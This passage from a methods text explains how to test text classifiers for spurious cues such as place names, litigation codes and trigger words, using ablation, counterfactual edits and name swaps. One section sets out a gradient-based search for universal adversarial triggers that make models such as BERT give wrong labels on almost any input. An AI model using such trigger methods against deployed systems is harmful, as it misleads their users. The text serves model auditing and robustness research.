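Accuracy can hide most of this effect. Suppose 40 of the 62 messages and 6 of the 10 really were urgent. The swap then turns 44 correct predictions into errors and 28 errors into correct predictions, so accuracy falls by only 4 points. McNemar's test on right and wrong answers gives (44 − 28)² / 72 = 3.6, which is not significant at the 5% level. The name pushes conflict cases towards the wrong label and other cases towards the right one, and the two effects partly cancel. A developer should therefore report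 accuracy separately for the conflict cases.

An effect can also be hard to see when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. If the probability of "urgent" falls from 0.999 to 0.99, the odds fall about tenfold, from 999:1 to 99:1. In a message with less evidence of urgency, the same change in the odds could flip the label. Averaging the log odds as well as the probability makes such changes visible.

Like the *z*-statistic, these tests treat the messages as independent. If many messages come from the same flood, a bootstrap can allow for this by recalculating the result many times on random samples of whole events, drawn with replacement.

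An average over all names can also hide opposite effects of individual names. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, therefore measured the effect of each name separately. They took 1,000 online comments from each of four sources and replaced a pronoun in each comment with the names of controversial public figures. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, some names raised the average score for one set of comments by more than 0.03, and others lowered it by almost 0.02. The highest and lowest scores for a single comment differed by 0.10 to 0.12 on average.

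These shifts were small, but they changed many labels. Among comments that the model labelled toxic with the pronoun, the name or both, 10 to 40% were labelled toxic in only one version, depending on the threshold for "toxic". Some of these labels may have changed because a name replaced the pronoun, regardless of which name it was. The gap between the highest and lowest score also tends to grow as a tester tries more names, so a test that measures this gap needs a control with the same number of replacements.

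### Testing the model or retraining it

Ablation at test time measures how much an existing model relies on a cue. Retraining without the cue produces a new model, and its accuracy measures how well a model can do on this data without the cue. Verma retrained without the Reuters tag, so the experiment could not settle whether the original classifier had used the tag.

If removing a cue at test time lowers accuracy a lot and retraining without it recovers nearly all of the loss, the first model depended on the cue but the data contained good substitutes. If accuracy stays low after retraining, the cue carried information about the label that the new model could not get elsewhere. That information may still be spurious, as a litigation code or a dateline would be.

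*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed retraining for another reason. When accuracy falls on inputs with parts removed, the model may lack information, or the inputs may be unfamiliar. Training a new model on inputs with the same parts removed makes them familiar. The paper notes that this method can miss completely redundant features, because accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that the results partly reflect the structure of the data, whatever model the tester is trying to explain. A reviewer checking whether a deployed classifier reacts to a town's name should therefore start with ablation at test time, without retraining.

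### Litigation codes in RVL-CDIP

Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, used both methods on the same cue, the identification codes stamped on document pages. RVL-CDIP, the most popular benchmark for document classification, contains 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letters, invoices and handwritten documents. The pages come from lawsuits against US tobacco companies, in which the parties stamped codes on their documents to keep track of them. Larson and Leach found codes on 92.0% of a sample of 11,200 pages.

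The codes have nothing to do with a page's document type, but they predict it well. Documents with neighbouring codes tend to belong to the same category, possibly because the companies kept similar papers in the same files. About 99.9% of the codes on "handwritten" pages begin with the digit 5. Larson and Leach trained a cue-only baseline on features of the codes, such as their digits, format and position on the page. It chose the right category 69.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. A classifier given only the pages' file names, which derive from the codes, reached 68.8%.

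To test whether trained models use the codes, Larson and Leach trained a detector to locate them. It found 96.8% of the codes on pages it had not been trained on. They then painted over the codes in white and deleted them from the text extracted by optical character recognition (OCR). The table gives accuracy on the 40,000 test pages for some of the models.

| Model | What it reads | Codes present | Codes removed at test time | Retrained without codes |
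|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | OCR text | 92.3% | 90.9% | 91.4% |
| RoBERTa | OCR text | 92.5% | 90.7% | 91.6% |
| Linear model on word counts | OCR text | 88.9% | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| LayoutLMv3 | OCR text, word positions and page image | 94.8% | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| DiT | Page image | 92.8% | 89.4% | 92.2% |
| Donut | Page image | 95.2% | 84.2% | not retrained |
| SigLIP, not trained on RVL-CDIP | Page image | 56.2% | 58.1% | not applicable |

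Removing the codes at test time lowered accuracy by 1.4 points for BERT, 1.8 for RoBERTa, and 3.1 to 4.8 for the seven image models that Larson and Leach trained themselves. Donut, which they tested as released, lost 11.0 points. It had been the most accurate model in the comparison, but without the codes it was less accurate than the linear model on word counts. Whether a model reads text or images does not fully explain these differences, because another released image model, DocXClassifier, lost only 0.9 points.

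Retraining without codes recovered about a third of BERT's loss, half of RoBERTa's and most of DiT's. The remaining loss was 0.9 points for both text models and between 0.3 and 1.0 for most of the others. Larson and Leach did not retrain Donut because of the computing required, so its 11-point loss measures how much the released model depends on the codes, but not how well a Donut trained without them would do.

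The linear model's results hardly changed, probably because it treats each code as a separate word and nearly every code is unique. BERT and RoBERTa split long numbers into fragments, so they can learn patterns in the leading digits that also apply to unseen codes. This supports the earlier suggestion that language models can generalise across numerals, although the audit did not test this explanation directly.

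#### Checking that the pages did not become harder

Removing a code could also make a page harder to classify for a legitimate reason, for example by erasing useful text underneath. Larson and Leach checked this with zero-shot models, which choose among the category names without any training on RVL-CDIP and so could not have learned which codes go with which category. Four that read images, and a commercial model called Jev that read the OCR text, gained between 0.3 and 1.8 points of accuracy when the codes were removed, so the pages had not become harder for these models.

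Jev lost 0.6 points when given the page images instead. The whole loss was on file folders, where its accuracy fell from 79.9% to 69.4%. A folder cover often has little on it except the code, so removing the code leaves an almost blank page. Blank folders cannot explain the losses of the trained image models, whose accuracy fell by 3.3 to 5.2 points on the other fifteen categories and changed by at most half a point on folders.

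#### Where the models use the codes

The audit also found 3,553 test pages whose content does not clearly support their label. On these pages, removing the codes lowered the scores of the image models by 11.6 to 18.3 points, and those of BERT, RoBERTa and two models that also use page layout by about 8 points. On the remaining pages, scores fell by 2.2 to 3.6 points for the image models and 0.8 to 1.4 points for the other four. The codes let a model reproduce a page's original label even when the content does not clearly support it.

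These 3,553 pages make up 9% of the test set, and by the audit's own figures they account for about a third of the accuracy that the image models lost and about half of what BERT lost. Larson and Leach write that most of the effect falls on these pages, which is true of the rate per page but not of the total. The concentration still fits the account of training given earlier, because pages with unsupported labels leave errors that the codes can correct but genuine cues cannot. When Larson and Leach trained and tested models on corrected labels, removing the codes lowered the scores of BERT and RoBERTa by only 0.3 and 0.4 points.

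The measured losses probably understate how much the models use the codes. A white box can still reveal a code's position and size, both of which correlate with the category. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), which reviews research on deletion tests, describes the same problem in other image tests, where the shape of the deleted region revealed the class. In text, a row of four mask tokens shows that the missing name was long. Using the same single placeholder for every name avoids this.

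### Whether the edit itself causes the change

The main objection to ablation is that it produces texts unlike anything in the training data. A model's response to strange text may reveal little about how it treats ordinary text.

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the least important word from a text for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. When asked what Tesla had spent Astor's money on, the model still answered correctly when only the word "did" was left of the question, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. In SNLI, the shortest hypotheses that kept the model's label averaged one and a half words. For hypotheses that follow from their premises, people chose the right label 27.7% of the time when shown the reduced versions, compared with 76.4% for the originals.

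A model that stays confident after a deletion may therefore not have found good evidence in the remaining words. A word's measured importance can also change abruptly as other words are removed. In one question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after Feng and colleagues deleted one other word. Testers should make each edit to the original text, not to a version they have already cut.

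Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) make the objection more precise in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. If the mask token never appears in the labelled data, nothing in that data determines how the classifier should respond to it. The response then depends partly on the model's random starting weights and other chance factors in training. The edit causes the drop, since nothing else has changed, but the size of the drop reflects these chance factors as well as what the model learned about the missing word.

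#### Choosing a less disruptive edit

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from inputs to BERT and RoBERTa, using ten training runs of each model. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured how far accuracy fell. It fell least when they replaced words with the mask token or blocked the model's attention to them. Deleting words lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than the best method, and replacing their embeddings with zeros lowered it by up to 10.5 points more. Averaging the model's predictions over plausible replacement words often did worse by more than 10 points, perhaps because a plausible word can change the meaning of the sentence.

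Removing one town's name should disturb a model much less than removing a fifth of the text. The ranking is still useful for models like BERT, but it does not apply to every model. Basu and Chakraborty tested language models that generate text from left to right, and masking made the models' output degenerate. Instead, they deleted words or replaced them with words from other texts.

Those two edits sometimes led to opposite conclusions. For Llama 3.2 on an inference task, the words that received the most attention beat 86.4% of the random sets when Basu and Chakraborty deleted the other words, but only 42.6% when they replaced them. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, the figures were 77.3% and 77.5%. In 5 of 28 such comparisons, switching from one edit to the other moved the result across the threshold for positive evidence. A developer should therefore try at least two kinds of edit, and trust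 the result more when the edits lead to the same conclusion.

Swapping one name for another avoids much of the problem because the result is an ordinary sentence. Some deletions also produce ordinary inputs. About 8% of the sampled pages in RVL-CDIP have no code, so BERT and RoBERTa had already trained on text without codes. The objection is therefore weaker for these results than for results from deletions that break the grammar.

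#### Changing the model or correcting its output

Another remedy is to train models on edited texts. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training example with most of its words removed and its label unchanged. This made models up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with words removed, but lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.7 points on average. Feng and colleagues trained models to be uncertain about texts reduced to a few words. Afterwards, the shortest version of a question that kept the model's answer averaged 5.0 words, up from 2.3, with little change in accuracy on full questions.

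Both remedies produce a different model, which may rely on the cue more or less than the original does. They suit developers who plan the test before training, but do not help a reviewer assess a classifier already in use.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the model unchanged and correct its output. They build on the finding that masking irrelevant parts of an input can push predictions towards one class. In one example, a classifier changed its prediction from "tumor" to "healthy" when the experimenters blacked out irrelevant parts of a brain scan but left the tumor visible.

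To measure this push, they compare how often the model predicts each class on original inputs and on randomly masked ones. Suppose a classifier calls 50% of messages urgent, but only 35% after random masking. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is then

0.35 × ln(0.35 / 0.50) + 0.65 × ln(0.65 / 0.50) ≈ 0.046

It would be zero if masking didn't change the overall shares. Here, masking generally pushes predictions towards "not urgent", which would account for part of any drop after masking "Harwick".

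The correction is a linear adjustment to the model's output scores, fitted so that predictions on masked inputs match those on the originals. It reduced the bias on images, tables and medical exam questions. When testing for a cue, the developer should fit the adjustment on texts with random words masked, because fitting it on texts with masked place names would cancel the effect the test is supposed to measure.

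### Names that the recogniser misses

Developers usually find place names with a named-entity recogniser, which can miss some of them. If it misses the only place name in a message, that message may never enter the test. If it finds "Harwick" but misses "#HarwickFlood" in the same message, the edited version still contains the cue.

Suppose the recogniser misses the name in 60 of the 400 messages, so the swap changes only 85% of them. If the name has the same effect in every message, a measured effect of 0.14 means the real effect is 0.14 / 0.85, or about 0.165.

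Recognisers also miss names from some countries more often than others. *Entity-Switched Datasets* (2020) replaced the personal names in a standard dataset with names from different countries. Older recognisers lost up to about 10 points of F1, with names from Indonesia and Vietnam among the worst. A recogniser built on BERT did worst on names from Ethiopia, Nigeria and the Philippines. Most of these errors were missed names, and the names the recognisers did mark were usually right.

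Place names seem to have the same problem. In *Leave no Place Behind* (2023), a standard recogniser favoured places in the United States, Europe and Australia. After further training on humanitarian documents, it found 191 places in Trinidad and Tobago, up from 92, but according to the paper nobody had checked whether the new matches were correct. A swap test based on a recogniser with this bias would mostly measure the effect of well-known places, although rarer names may have more lopsided counts in the training data.

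For this reason, missing a name is worse than marking a word that is not a name. Cafferata, Demarco and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response*, point out that experts can easily dismiss a false match when they review a document, but may never notice a missing one. Testers can miss fewer names by also searching for every name on the data screen's list, including hashtags, abbreviations and shortened forms. They should then read a sample of the edited texts to check for any remaining copies of the name.

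### Cues that back each other up

Removing a cue may have no effect because another cue supplies the same information. In the earlier example, either "Harwick" or "trapped" was enough to make the classifier predict "urgent", so a tester who removes one word at a time from a message that contains both would conclude that neither matters.

The solution is to remove the words separately and then together. In this example, neither deletion alone changes the probability, but deleting both words lowers it by 0.8. A joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects shows that either cue can substitute for the other. A test that removes two words also needs a control that removes two others.

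A text that names a place often contains other clues to it. A message about Harwick may also mention its river, a street or the local area code. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) describes the same difficulty with company names in headlines. It replaced full names, shortened forms such as "Costco" and abbreviations, but other details in a headline could still reveal the company. A headline about the next iPhone, for example, identifies Apple without naming it.

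A tester can look for backup cues by listing the words that appear unusually often alongside the suspected name, then removing them as a group. Testing every combination is impractical, since even ten cues can be combined in 1,023 ways. The tester can reasonably start by removing all the suspected cues together and divide the group only if this has an effect. If it has none, the model may still be relying on cues that nobody has identified.

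### Numbers and names that carry meaning

Some edits change the output because they remove relevant information. Prabhakaran and colleagues note that a sentiment model should react to the name when somebody is compared to Hitler or to Gandhi. Numbers raise this problem more often. A disaster tweet that reports 23 deaths would probably stop being critical if the number became 0, and changing "3 out of 10" to "8 out of 10" in a film review reverses the reviewer's opinion.

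Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, measured how much information names and numbers can carry. They had GPT-4o-mini read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and estimate the risk of a credit-rating downgrade. With the original transcripts, a one-standard-deviation increase in the model's estimate corresponded to a 6.1-percentage-point rise in the chance of a downgrade over the following year. When type markers replaced names, numbers and other entities, the rise was 4.7 points. Restoring only the numbers, or only the names of companies and people, while the other entities stayed masked increased it to 5.8 points. Restoring only the places increased it to 4.9.

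The calls took place after the period covered by the model's training data, so the model was probably not relying on memorized information about later downgrades. Wu and colleagues suggest that names and numbers help the model interpret the rest of the text. Laying off 10,000 people may signal trouble at a struggling retailer but careful management at a profitable technology company. Replacing the name and number with markers makes the two announcements look the same. They estimate that about 59% of the lost predictive power came from changes in how the model assessed the same passages, and the rest from changes in which passages it relied on.

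How much useful information masking removes depends on the task. *Textwash* (2022), which presents a tool for anonymising text, reports that a sentiment classifier scored 92.82% on original texts and 91.98% on anonymised ones. For that task, masking names and numbers removed little that the classifier needed. A drop after masking every number in a set of financial reports would be much weaker evidence of a shortcut than a drop on the sentiment task, because the classifier may legitimately need those numbers.

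A tester who suspects that a model relies on a number should therefore replace it with another number that leaves the correct label unchanged, instead of masking it. Blind relabelling of a sample, as in the earlier test of necessity, can check whether the correct label has stayed the same. If people often choose a different label, the model's changed predictions on those texts may be correct, and the tester should not count them as evidence that it relies on a spurious cue.

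## Counterfactual edits and insertion tests

A test set may contain only a few harmless messages from Harwick, even though these are the most likely to expose a shortcut based on the town's name. In adversarial probing, the tester therefore writes new inputs for which the suspected shortcut would give the wrong answer.

A counterfactual edit changes the cue but keeps the correct label, so the prediction should stay the same. The tester can also keep the cue and edit the rest of the text so that the correct label changes, and the prediction should then change too. The table shows four common tests applied to an invented urgent message, "Two people trapped on a roof in Harwick since Tuesday".

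| Test | Example | Failure rate to compute | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance test | Replace "Harwick" with "Tarnley" | Share of messages whose prediction changes | The prediction depends on which town the message names |
| Contrast set | "The two people trapped on a roof in Harwick on Tuesday are safe at home", which is not urgent | Share of pairs with at least one wrong prediction | The unchanged wording outweighs the change in meaning |
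| Insertion test | Add "in Harwick" to a harmless message and "in Tarnley" to a copy of it | Share called urgent with "Harwick", minus the share with "Tarnley" | The name pushes the model towards a wrong answer |
| Trigger search | Have a program find the word that turns most harmless messages "urgent" | Share of new messages that the word flips, minus the share that random words flip | Some word can override the rest of the message |

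### Swapping names and places

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language models much as engineers test other software. Its invariance tests compare a model's predictions before and after an edit, so they work on unlabelled text. A test fails if the predicted label changes and the probability moves by more than 0.1, so small shifts across a decision boundary don't count as failures.

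The sentiment tests used tweets to airlines. In one tweet, a customer hoped JetBlue would be the first to fly to Cuba, and the edit changed "Cuba" to "Canada". The table gives the failure rates for three commercial services and two models trained on film reviews.

| Edit | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch locations | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
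| Switch people's names | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| Exchange one neutral word for another | 9.4% | 16.2% | 12.4% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |

Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that all five models are sensitive to changes of name, but only Google's and Amazon's failed more often when locations were changed than when neutral words were, by 4.6 and 2.4 percentage points. The neutral words are a rough control, since the paper does not describe matching the edits for length or position. Even so, a 7% failure rate on location changes is weak evidence of sensitivity to place names if swapping "the" for "our" produces a 9% failure rate.

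CheckList also tested whether models can tell if two questions ask the same thing. This test is more revealing because a model that relies on matching names will answer wrongly. CheckList kept a question's first word and its names, and had a language model rewrite the rest. In one pair, the first question asked whether it would be hard to get a US visa if Donald Trump were elected, and the second asked whether the US would accept Donald Trump. BERT wrongly called 30.0% of these pairs duplicates, and RoBERTa 32.8%.

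The paper's best control is a reading test. BERT was given sentences such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor is. It wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time, but when the man was the doctor, it wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time. Difficulty with negation cannot explain the gap, because the two versions have the same grammar and the same kinds of words. With "secretary" in place of "doctor", the pattern reversed: BERT wrongly chose the man 4.0% of the time and the woman 60.5% of the time.

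### Changing the answer and keeping the cue

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to edit test examples slightly, usually to reverse the correct label. The rest of the wording stayed the same, including any spurious cues. In one negative film review, a "promising" premise became "perfect" and "copious" gags became "hilarious". The experts worked without seeing any model's predictions so that their edits wouldn't target that model's mistakes. Most edits took one to three minutes.

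A model's consistency is the share of sets in which it gets every version right, including the original. On IMDB film reviews, BERT's accuracy was 93.8% on the originals and 84.2% on the edited versions, and its consistency was 77.8%. People scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions, so the edited reviews were not harder to understand. BERT's figures imply that it was almost never wrong on both versions, so in about 22% of the pairs it gave both reviews the same label even though the opinion had reversed.

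A contrast set does not identify which words caused an error. The model may have relied on a director's name or given too much weight to praise left over from the original text. To isolate the effect of a name, the tester needs a second copy of each edited text with only the name changed. Suppose a model labels 34 of 100 harmless messages urgent when they mention Harwick, but only 15 when Tarnley replaces Harwick. The name then accounts for 19 percentage points of the error rate, and the other 15 have some other cause.

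### Inserting a suspect word

An insertion test adds the cue to texts that did not contain it. Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021) studied Perspective API, a public toxicity classifier, in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*. For each of seven countries, they first collected words that were unusually common in tweets the classifier scored as toxic. They then replaced "person" with each word in 33 template sentences, such as "I am going to the movies with a person".

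Two sentences that differ in one word illustrate the problem. "You are a Tamilian!" scored 0.74 for toxicity, and "You are a Californian!" scored 0.17. Both words describe where somebody comes from, so "Californian" serves as a matched control.

The templates ranged from friendly to hostile, and a word's effect depended on the template. Strong insults raised the score in all of them. "Muslim" and "feminist" mostly raised scores in the middle of the range, probably because a clearly hostile sentence leaves little room for the score to rise. A tester should therefore insert the suspect word into borderline texts as well as obviously harmless ones.

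Testing many words creates the problem that some will stand out by chance. *Identity or Prompt Noise?*, a study of models that write computer code, offers a correction. *Identity or Prompt Noise?* (2026) assigned models identities from 112 countries and 234 occupations, with ten generic nouns as controls, and measured how much the average results varied between identities. It then removed the variation expected from sampling alone:

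excess = √max(0, observed² − chance²)

If the average scores for 50 towns have a standard deviation of 0.030 and chance alone would produce 0.020, the excess is about 0.022. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) similarly subtracts a baseline refusal rate when testing prompt filters for trigger words.

### Searching for trigger words

The tests so far require someone to suspect a particular cue first. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, wrote a program that searches for cues. It puts a filler word such as "the" in front of every text in a batch and chooses a wrong label as its target. It uses the gradient to quickly estimate how much each word in the vocabulary would raise the probability of that label. The program tries the most promising words, keeps the best and repeats the process on new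 batches. Wallace and colleagues ran the search on development data and measured the result on separate test data.

"Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP" searched for triggers, words that cause errors when added to any input, in models trained on SNLI, an inference dataset written by crowd workers. Adding "nobody" to the start of the hypothesis lowered one model's accuracy on entailment examples from 89.5% to 0.03%. Accuracy fell from 90.9% to 0.5% in a model that wasn't used to find the triggers, which suggests that the models had learned the same association from the data. On contradictions, the best triggers lowered accuracy by only about 8 to 19 points on average.

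"Nobody" is imperfect evidence because it can change what a hypothesis means, so the old label may no longer be correct. "Championship" is more convincing because it has no obvious connection with contradiction, yet it lowered accuracy on entailment examples to 0.83%. In the sentiment tests, Wallace and colleagues barred the program from using opinion words such as "amazing". It produced "zoning tapping fiennes", which includes an actor's surname and reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

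The models were small by later standards, and a trigger is the most damaging word out of thousands. The failure rate it causes therefore measures how badly a word can mislead the model, rather than how much the model uses that word in ordinary text, where it may be rare and appear in a natural position. Replacing the word in real texts that contain it would measure that use.

### Names from different countries

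Barriere and Cifuentes (2024), in *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, ran a name-swap test on four ready-made tweet classifiers, including a sentiment classifier with more than four million downloads a month. They collected 8,891 random English tweets and used a named-entity recogniser to find people's names. For each country, they made 50 versions of each tweet, replacing these names with common ones from that country and keeping the gender of the original.

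The table gives the percentage change in the number of tweets assigned to each class, compared with the original tweets.

| Names from | Negative sentiment | Optimism | Anger | Hate speech | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +5.4 | +0.6 | +2.7 | +23.5 | +4.8 |
| United States | +5.0 | −0.5 | +4.0 | +22.0 | +6.1 |
| India | +7.9 | −6.1 | +8.7 | +10.0 | −1.6 |
| France | +7.7 | −5.1 | −2.5 | +10.5 | +0.1 |
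| Poland | +3.4 | −13.7 | −2.4 | +9.5 | −1.3 |
| Turkey | +6.8 | −11.9 | +4.8 | +7.5 | −0.3 |
| Morocco | +4.2 | −33.2 | +60.3 | +2.0 | −4.9 |

Names from every country made the sentiment predictions more negative. Barriere and Cifuentes think this is because the edited tweets were slightly unnatural. It is therefore more useful to compare countries with each other, since all of them had the same kind of edit. Moroccan names raised predictions of anger by 60.3%, while French names lowered them by 2.5%.

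The large percentage changes for hate speech start from a small base. With British names, hate predictions rose by 23.5% while all other predictions fell by only 0.2%, which implies that the classifier labelled only about 1% of the original tweets as hate speech. The rise is therefore roughly two extra tweets per thousand, which could still matter to a platform that automatically removes tweets labelled as hate speech.

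The study used no correct labels, so it counts changed predictions rather than errors. But two versions of a tweet that differ only in an ordinary person's name should usually have the same label, so when the predictions differ, at least one is usually wrong. Some of the original names presumably belonged to public figures, and replacing those could change the correct label. In a manual check of 100 detections, 88% were people's names.

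The classifiers may be reacting, at least in part, to how unfamiliar a name is rather than to nationality. Among versions of the same tweet, sentiment tended to be less positive when the underlying language model gave the name a lower probability, though the correlation was weak (−0.14 overall). Averages by country also don't show whether most Moroccan names raise the anger score or a few names raise it a great deal.

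### UNMASK: from a proposed pattern to a tested one

Most of these tests require someone to suspect a particular cue first. *UNMASK*, by Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), automates the whole process, from proposing patterns to repairing the model. They applied it mainly to BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MultiNLI, the more varied of the two large inference datasets.

1. **Proposing patterns.** GPT-4o reads batches drawn from 5,000 training examples without their labels. It describes surface patterns and writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. After checks for faulty code and duplicates, 172 of 625 proposals remained.
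2. **Testing the association.** Fisher's exact test calculates how likely an imbalance at least as large would be if the pattern and the label were unrelated. Unlike the *z*-statistic, it is reliable for small counts. A correction controls the false discovery rate, and patterns must also have an odds ratio of at least 1.5.
3. **Replicating it.** Each surviving pattern has to pass again on the 30% of examples held back. The ten that score best on a mix of odds ratio, coverage and precision go forward.
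4. **Screening on conflict cases.** The program takes examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. It checks whether the model predicts the associated label more often there than on examples without the pattern.
5. **Editing.** GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern and keep the correct label. The code from step 1 confirms that the pattern is gone. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the new version without seeing the intended label, and the program rejects edits where the two differ.
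6. **Measuring the shift.** For each pair, the program calculates

Δ*p* = *p*(associated label | edited text) − *p*(associated label | original text)

A paired *t*-test then checks whether the average is below zero. UNMASK confirms a pattern if the probability falls by more than 3 points on average and the result is significant at the 1% level.

All ten patterns passed the screen in step 4 on both models. The edits then confirmed nine of them on BERT and six on RoBERTa, the same ones in all three training runs. The table shows six of the ten.

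| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Mean shift (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
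| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

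The pattern with the highest odds ratio failed the test on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that neither model uses it, and that a strong association in the data does not guarantee reliance. They are right that association does not guarantee reliance, but this pattern is a poor example. Its estimated shift of 7.4 points is larger than that of two patterns the test confirmed on BERT, and it failed because only 27 pairs were available. The paper's estimated chance of detecting an effect of that size is 34%, and raising it to 80% at the 1% significance level would take about 120 pairs. We therefore don't know whether the models use this pattern.

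The difference between BERT and RoBERTa is better evidence, because both models received the same edited texts. Across the 78 pairs for the pattern with "there" and "no", BERT's shift was significant (*p* = 0.0025) and RoBERTa's was not (*p* = 0.91). If the edits had just made the examples harder, RoBERTa's confidence should have fallen as well.

That reasoning doesn't apply to the six patterns that both models appeared to use. UNMASK has no matched control edit, and it edited only inference examples where the pattern agreed with the correct label. Any edit that made the model less sure of the right answer would therefore count as evidence that it relied on the pattern. This is especially a problem when the edit removes words shared by the premise and hypothesis, because entailment is easier to see when the hypothesis repeats the premise than when every word is paraphrased. An edit that changed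 the same number of words but kept the overlap would show how much this matters.

#### Why the sentiment patterns failed

Ravuru and Srivastava also tried UNMASK on two film-review datasets, SST-2 and IMDB, with one training run of BERT. All the top patterns were lists of opinion words, such as "superb" or "terrible". Five patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDB had enough examples to test, and the edits confirmed none of them. The average shifts were 0.26 points on SST-2 and 0.67 on IMDB.

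They expected this, because opinion words are what the task measures, and they describe the result as the test working correctly. But the design of the edits could produce the same result. An edit that removes "terrible" must keep the review negative by expressing the same opinion in other words. Any competent classifier would still call the new version negative, even if it had relied on "terrible" in the original. IMDB reviews also average 231 tokens, so plenty of other evidence remains.

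The null result rules out a model that responds only to the exact words on the list, but not one that labels a review negative whenever "terrible" appears. Testing for that would require reviews in which the word's usual sentiment conflicts with the reviewer's opinion, such as "The villain does terrible things, and I loved every minute".

The results on CivilComments also count against their explanation. Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" were one of the confirmed patterns, and removing them lowered BERT's toxicity probability by 66.8 points, more than any other pattern. Insults are as much a part of toxicity as opinion words are of sentiment, so if genuine cues should produce no shift, insults should not have produced one. UNMASK's edits measure whether a model uses a pattern, but a person still has to decide whether the pattern is spurious.

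#### Repairing the models

The lines of code can also group the training data without hand labelling, for example into contradictions with and without negation. Ravuru and Srivastava used these groups in several existing repair methods.

The inference models were tested on HANS, a test set in which the hypothesis reuses words from the premise but often does not follow from it. The best method reweighted the groups and trained the main model alongside a small one that saw only the patterns, so that the main model had less to gain from learning them. It raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.58 points, from 52.4% to 65.0%, and lowered its accuracy on MultiNLI by no more than 1.2 points. RoBERTa started higher on HANS, at 74.5%, and gained 4.1 points.

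On CivilComments, retraining only the final layer on groups of equal size worked best. BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above a published 70.1% for the same method with hand-labelled groups, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. The 71.8% result excludes the one pattern that failed a stricter test on BERT, in which the edits removed one pattern at a time. Including that pattern gave a worst-group accuracy of 70.7%, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

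The same final-layer method did badly on the inference task. It reduced BERT's average probability shift by 62%, but BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI fell by 3.4 points, and its worst-group accuracy, with groups based on label and negation, fell from 62.1% to 37.9%. A smaller shift alone doesn't show that a repair worked, because a model that had become less certain about everything would also show smaller shifts.

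#### Reward-model data

A reward model scores another language model's answers, usually so that training can favour the better ones. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the discovery stages of UNMASK on RewardBench2, a collection of prompts with preferred and rejected answers. In the safety section, an answer was far more likely to be preferred if the prompt concerned personal information and the answer contained a refusal phrase (odds ratio 161). In the mathematics section, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had an odds ratio of 22.7. In a section about staying on topic, answers of more than 300 words were rejected more often. None of the 95 patterns tested in the section on following precise instructions was significant.

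The paper describes these as known biases of reward models, but it did not test any reward model for them. They are associations in the data, and some may be reasonable, since refusing to reveal personal information, for example, is often the right answer.

UNMASK can only find patterns that fit in a line of code, so it misses shortcuts based on topic or writing style. It also removes several patterns at once when they occur together, so the shift measured for one pattern includes the effects of the others. One full run for the inference task cost $9.54 in model fees, so a developer could easily afford to add control edits.

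### Whether an edit keeps the label

Every counterfactual test assumes that the edit did not change the correct label. Ravuru and Srivastava had one graduate-level reviewer check 100 edits that UNMASK had accepted, and 94 kept their label (49 of 50 for toxicity and 45 of 50 for inference). All five inference failures were borderline cases, such as an edit that softened "never" to "rarely".

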